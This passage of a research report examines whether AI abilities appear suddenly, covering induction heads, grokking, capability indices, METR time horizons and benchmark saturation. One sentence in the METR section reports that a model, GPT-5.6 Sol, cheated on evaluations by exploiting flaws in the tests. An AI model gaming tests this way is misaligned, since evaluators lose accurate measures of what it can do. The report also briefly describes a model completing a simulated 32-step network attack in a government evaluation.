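Abilities can also appear suddenly during a single training run. The best-known example in language models is the *induction head*, a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. Each layer of a transformer has several *attention heads* that work in parallel, and each learns which earlier tokens to draw information from.

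Suppose an article mentions someone called Marta Kowalczyk and later uses the name "Marta" again. A model that knows only which words usually follow "Marta" will probably guess wrong, because the surname is rare. A model with an induction head gets it right in two steps:

- When it reads "Kowalczyk" the first time, a head in an early layer looks one token back and records at that position that the previous token was "Marta".
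- When it reaches the second "Marta", a head in a later layer looks for a position with that record, finds "Kowalczyk" and makes it more likely as the next word.

(Real models split most surnames into several tokens, and they then repeat the second step for each one.)

Neither head can do this alone, because the second head searches for the record and nothing else uses the record for this purpose. Half of the mechanism therefore brings little benefit, which probably helps explain why the ability appears abruptly.

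Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described this transition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the study among those that extended research on neural networks' internal mechanisms from images to language. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses earlier text. This measure improved sharply during a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed, while the average loss showed only a small bump. The evidence that the heads caused the improvement was strong for small models without some of the usual components, but mostly correlational for larger models.

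Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They examined Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters eventually solved it, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed.

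In the training run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. In the same interval, some heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the previous token or the token to copy. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy on the earlier one, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could. The rest of the network must therefore have been nearly ready, but the earlier copy lacked the right attention patterns.

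"Sudden" here means within about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, because most of the saved copies are that far apart. Checking every step could show a gradual change. The main tests used a single prompt for each task, although Baherwani and colleagues report that the findings hold with more prompts.

### Grokking

A neural network sometimes improves on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named this delayed generalisation *grokking* in 2022. In one of their experiments, a small transformer learned division in *modular arithmetic*, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million steps to do equally well on examples it hadn't seen.

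Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their network added numbers, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

After grokking, the network treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, so the answer is 2. In general, if $w$ is the angle for one unit, the network can combine the two numbers with the school formula

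$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \,\cos wb - \sin wa \,\sin wb$$

It then gives the highest score to the answer $c$ that maximizes $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is the correct sum. It does this for several values of $w$ at once, because neighbouring answers on a single circle get almost the same score.

Nanda and colleagues divided the training of their main example into three phases:

| Training so far | What happens inside | Score on unseen pairs |
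|---|---|---|
| up to about 1,400 rounds | the network memorises the training pairs | very poor |
| about 1,400 to 9,400 rounds | it builds the rotation method alongside the memorised answers | still poor |
| about 9,400 to 14,000 rounds | it loses the memorised answers | rises rapidly to almost perfect |

They tracked the second phase with two internal measures. For the first, they removed everything from the network's output except the part that comes from the rotation method, and found that this part was improving before the test score changed. For the second, they removed only that part and found that performance on the training pairs got worse during this phase, which meant the network was coming to rely on it.

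The network keeps changing after its training score is perfect because training also penalises large weights. One compact rule needs less total weight than thousands of separate answers, so the penalty gradually shifts the network towards the rule. The score on unseen pairs jumps late because the memorised answers interfere until training removes them.

So in grokking, the test score changes suddenly even though the mechanism changes gradually. An assessor who saw only the test scores would think the new method appeared thousands of training rounds later than it did. But the internal measures aren't a general warning system, because Nanda and colleagues could define them only after working out which method the network was using.

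Grokking experiments usually train a small network repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. Large language models see far more varied text and, as Du and colleagues note, don't usually fit all of it closely. They might still memorise part of their data, such as simple sums, and later learn the rule for it.

### Small jumps in a smooth average

Schaeffer and colleagues argue from the fact that the loss falls smoothly as models grow. But the loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and an average can be smooth even if everything in it changes abruptly.

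Baherwani and colleagues built a puzzle in which a network receives 16 random bits (0s and 1s) and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit indicates whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is odd or even, and the network has to discover which three. Knowing two of them doesn't help, because the third still makes odd and even equally likely. The task gives no partial credit under any metric, so progress on each output bit has to be abrupt.

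That is roughly what happened. The network learned the output bits at different times, with a sharp drop in the loss each time, and the order depended on the random seed. With only 16 bits to learn, the total loss had visible plateaus and steps. The hard part was learning which inputs to attend to, because when the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the right ones, it learned the whole puzzle smoothly and almost at once.

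Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that language modelling as a whole may work like this. On their hypothesis, predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, which they call *quanta*. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most often needed skills first. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill is needed in proportion to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the loss that it could still remove is roughly proportional to

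$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a smooth curve of the same kind that researchers find when they plot loss against model size. If $\alpha$ is 1, the numbers are:

| Skills learned | Share of the removable loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% |

Each tenfold increase in skills removes about nine-tenths of what was left. The 101st skill alone removes only about 0.006 per cent of the original total, far too little to see on a graph. But a task that needs several skills becomes possible only when the model has all of them, and the 101st may be the last one a particular task needs.

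Michaud and colleagues got this result in an artificial task made up of many puzzles like the one above. In real language models, they found some tokens whose loss fell sharply at a particular model size and others whose loss fell gradually, perhaps because those tokens draw on several skills. A smooth loss curve can't confirm the hypothesis by itself, because many other processes produce curves of the same shape. Schaeffer and colleagues call the hypothesis very interesting and think some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

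Sara Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for such hidden steps in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025). If a model suddenly learns to carry digits at one point in training and a rule of grammar at another, the average loss barely changes either time because few examples depend on either skill. Their method tracks the loss on each example separately and splits its changes by the direction in which the model's weights were moving. It then groups the examples that improved at the same time and in the same way. In arithmetic and in ordinary text, some of these groups shared a recognisable skill.

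This is good evidence that a smooth loss doesn't rule out sudden learning, but weaker evidence about how common sudden learning is, because the method searches through many examples and directions for groups that change together, and people then judge whether each group makes sense. The experiments also used models far smaller than those in everyday use.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one letter at a time. They tracked the length of its words, how many were real or misspelt, and the range of its vocabulary. Early in training, several of these measures changed together as the model went from writing fragments to writing whole words, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

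Hong and Hong argue that this avoids the problem of all-or-nothing scoring because their measures are continuous. That isn't entirely convincing, since a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. Their measures also describe only the text the model produced, so they can't establish a change in how the model produces it.

### Mechanism and score

The table sorts the cases in this section by whether the mechanism changed and whether the score jumped.

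| Case | Did the mechanism change? | Did the score jump? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 models adding four-digit numbers | no sign of it | yes if the whole answer must be right, no if wrong symbols are counted |
| Du and colleagues' exams and word problems | unknown | no, it stayed at chance and then rose gradually |
| Adding numbers longer than those in training | probably, in the models that succeeded | yes for a typical series of single models, no for the average |
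| Pythia models continuing a sequence | yes, new attention patterns | yes, between two saved copies |
| Induction heads | yes | yes for the use of earlier text, barely for the average loss |
| Grokking | yes, gradually | yes, after the new method had formed |
| The 16-bit puzzle | yes, for one output bit after another | yes for each bit, and in steps for the total |
| Small model writing Shakespeare | unknown | yes for its vocabulary, no for the loss |
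| Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis | yes, a great many times | no for the average loss, yes for some single tokens |

The entry in the first row is "no sign of it" rather than "no" because Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's answers without access to its weights. A model that switched from one way of adding to a slightly better one could have produced the same smooth curve.

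## Has the best available AI improved in jumps?

A model can gain an ability abruptly in training without raising the world's best score, because another model may already be ahead of it. We can check whether the best score has jumped by using the AI Impacts measure described at the start of this report, which expresses a sudden gain as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

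### Jumps in older technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on large jumps in 38 technological trends. A large jump meant more than a century of progress, clearly outside any plausible reading of the past trend. On average, each trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a large jump in any given year, but these jumps produced about 14 per cent of all the progress in the data. Nearly a third of the trends had at least one, but because of how the team chose the trends, that share is at best an upper bound for technology in general.

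Whether an event counts as a jump depends heavily on the metric. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a huge jump in the speed of short messages, which had taken over a week by ship. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but they brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

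The assumed trend matters just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, than in other metrics. The two AI trends in the study had no substantial jumps. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that was an important advance in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

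### A step and a steeper slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, covers too little history for a jump of a century to mean much, but we can still look for smaller ones. These are some of the leading models since GPT-4:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
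| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

(The values come from several editions of the index, so differences of a few tenths mean little.)

The clearest candidate for a jump is o1-mini, which OpenAI released alongside o1-preview. They were its first reasoning models. o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been released less than three months earlier. Epoch AI puts the earlier rate of progress at about 8 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 6.6 points takes about ten months, so o1-mini was about seven months ahead of the trend. Progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 3.4 points a year, and against that rate o1-mini was about 21 months ahead.

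Both figures are well below the ten years that AI Impacts required for even a smaller jump. The size of the step is uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0.

The change in slope has mattered more. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. A steeper slope needn't put any single model far ahead of the one before it, but the extra progress accumulates. Over the 29 months to September 2026, gaining 15 points a year instead of 8 adds about 17 points, or roughly two years of progress at the old rate.

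Such a bend can appear without any one technology speeding up. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. If a faster-improving technology starts behind a slower one and overtakes it, the record follows the slower one until that point and the faster one afterwards. Grace noticed the same pattern in altitude records, where rockets overtook older methods. Someone who tracked only the faster-improving technology might have foreseen the change.

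Sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincide with jumps. In Grace's data, 15 trends had such a change, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. The same may be true of the index. Epoch AI compared how well several curves fit four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two separate straight lines fit those three best. The lines don't have to meet, so they allow for a jump as well as a change of slope.

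All of this assumes that the index's units are equally spaced, which is partly a convention. Gregory Lewis's essay *General capability* also objects that the choice of benchmarks depends partly on the models themselves. The order of the models is much more reliable, but it can't by itself distinguish a jump from steady progress.

A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a jump in AI capability from a change in the rate of improvement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had spent eleven weeks studying progress at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own index, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

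In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule out a single step at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of improvement, but grants that the public models alone could fit that pattern. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an informal post, fits the same chart with both a step at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

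One company's models can also start improving faster without the best available AI doing so. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best public score rose by about 16 points a year, only slightly faster than the trend since 2024.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, mentioned earlier, has a more familiar unit than the index. It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself is usually much faster.

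METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate. METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

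$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is an item response theory model that uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. With a horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7, for example, a model would complete about 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

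| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values predate a March 2026 correction that, according to METR (2026), lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

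The horizon values lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though on an ordinary graph in hours nearly all the progress seems to come at the end. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months.

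The largest apparent step near the end is from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon in about ten weeks. At one doubling every four months, that much progress would take nearly five months, so Opus 4.6 was only two or three months ahead of the trend. Even this lead may be noise, because METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 had a 95 per cent interval from under two hours to over twenty.

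The interval is so wide because the task suite contained few long tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model often fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, there is little data to constrain the upper end of the fitted curve, and small choices in the analysis can change the estimate substantially. METR therefore warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

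Changing the test suite can also change the estimates. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, more than an hour shorter than in the table. With METR's larger suite (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests so often that its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

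In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This almost exactly matches a projection from the older figures, in which 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every four months, becomes about 40 hours in September. The agreement is only rough support for a smooth trend, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

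The update also included work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We can't infer from a smooth trend on checkable tasks whether abilities like these will improve smoothly.

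### From steady gains to sudden usefulness

As in the 20-step task described earlier, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ will finish a job of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, if mistakes are independent and one is enough to ruin the job. The longest job with even odds of success therefore has

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 99 per cent reliability that is about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent about 693. Most tests of single steps would barely register the difference between the two models, but one can do jobs ten times as long.

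Each time the error rate halves, the length of job a model can manage roughly doubles. A steady fall in errors would therefore be enough to produce an exponential trend like METR's. For a job of fixed length, the same steady fall produces a fairly steep rise. Suppose the error rate halves every four months and the job has 200 steps:

| Month | Errors per 100 steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
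| 0 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 8 | 1 | 13% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 37% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 61% |

Usefulness can change even more abruptly than this. If a person needs ten hours to do the job and one hour to check the model's attempt, trying the model first saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time. A sensible employer would ignore the model in month 4 and use it routinely in month 8. Similarly, planes had been getting faster for years before the first non-stop transatlantic flight, but their speed did not reduce the record time for crossing the Atlantic until they had enough range to cross it.

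The formula ignores recovery from mistakes. If a model that is 99 per cent reliable at each step notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the model again has even odds of completing a job of about 693 steps. Better checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in errors, although it takes extra time and can't undo something like a deleted database.

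Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named some of the words at every turn and asked for a running total. The models only had to look up numbers and add them, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were perfect at a single turn.

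Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones, so the long context wasn't the only cause. Larger models still showed this effect, but reasoning models didn't. This may partly explain why reasoning models made such a difference to long tasks, since they were more likely to get each step right and their mistakes didn't lead to further ones.

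METR's data show another limit of the simple formula. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If failure were bad luck at some step, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. Many failures must come from particular steps the model can't do, and a new model that can do those steps will suddenly be able to complete tasks the old one always failed.

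### Thirty-two steps into a network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, averaged 22 and was the first to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

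The step count rose by about 40 per cent, while the share of completed attacks rose from zero to 30 per cent. The seven attempts that Mythos didn't finish averaged only about 18 steps, so most of its attempts got little further than the older model usually did. A defender has good reason to care more about the three it completed. But ten attempts are too few to measure the completion rate well, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

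If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that completed an average of 16 before its first failure would finish about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts, which is weak evidence that some of the later steps were harder than the rest. The result could also be chance, since such a model would fail all ten attempts about 9 per cent of the time.

Sudden changes like this one can average out across many jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some kinds of code. A team that mostly needs training runs monitored may already have seen an abrupt change in its work, even though a team that needs those kinds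 of code has not yet seen one.

These rates are also far from dependable automation. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, compared with about four hours for Mythos on METR's tasks. Real work is messier than a benchmark. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's researchers know their work far better than METR's contractors know their tasks, and so need less time for the same work.

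### FrontierMath Tier 4

The sharpest recent rise on a mathematics benchmark came on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. It later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original set had 50 problems, and Epoch AI replaced it in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors can lower scores. If a fifth of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect mathematician will score about 80 per cent, and correcting the key will raise the score to 100 although the mathematician hasn't improved. Corrections can't explain most of the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent, but they make its exact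 size meaningless.

Two scores 14 months apart also cannot show whether the rise was sudden. The benchmark had no earlier trend to compare it with, so we cannot tell how many years of past progress the rise equals. Laboratories and institutes build new benchmarks largely because models have mastered the old ones, so scores on a new one, like those on ARC-AGI-3, usually start near zero and rise quickly. A Tier 4 score already at its maximum would not rise even if a model became twice as good at mathematics.
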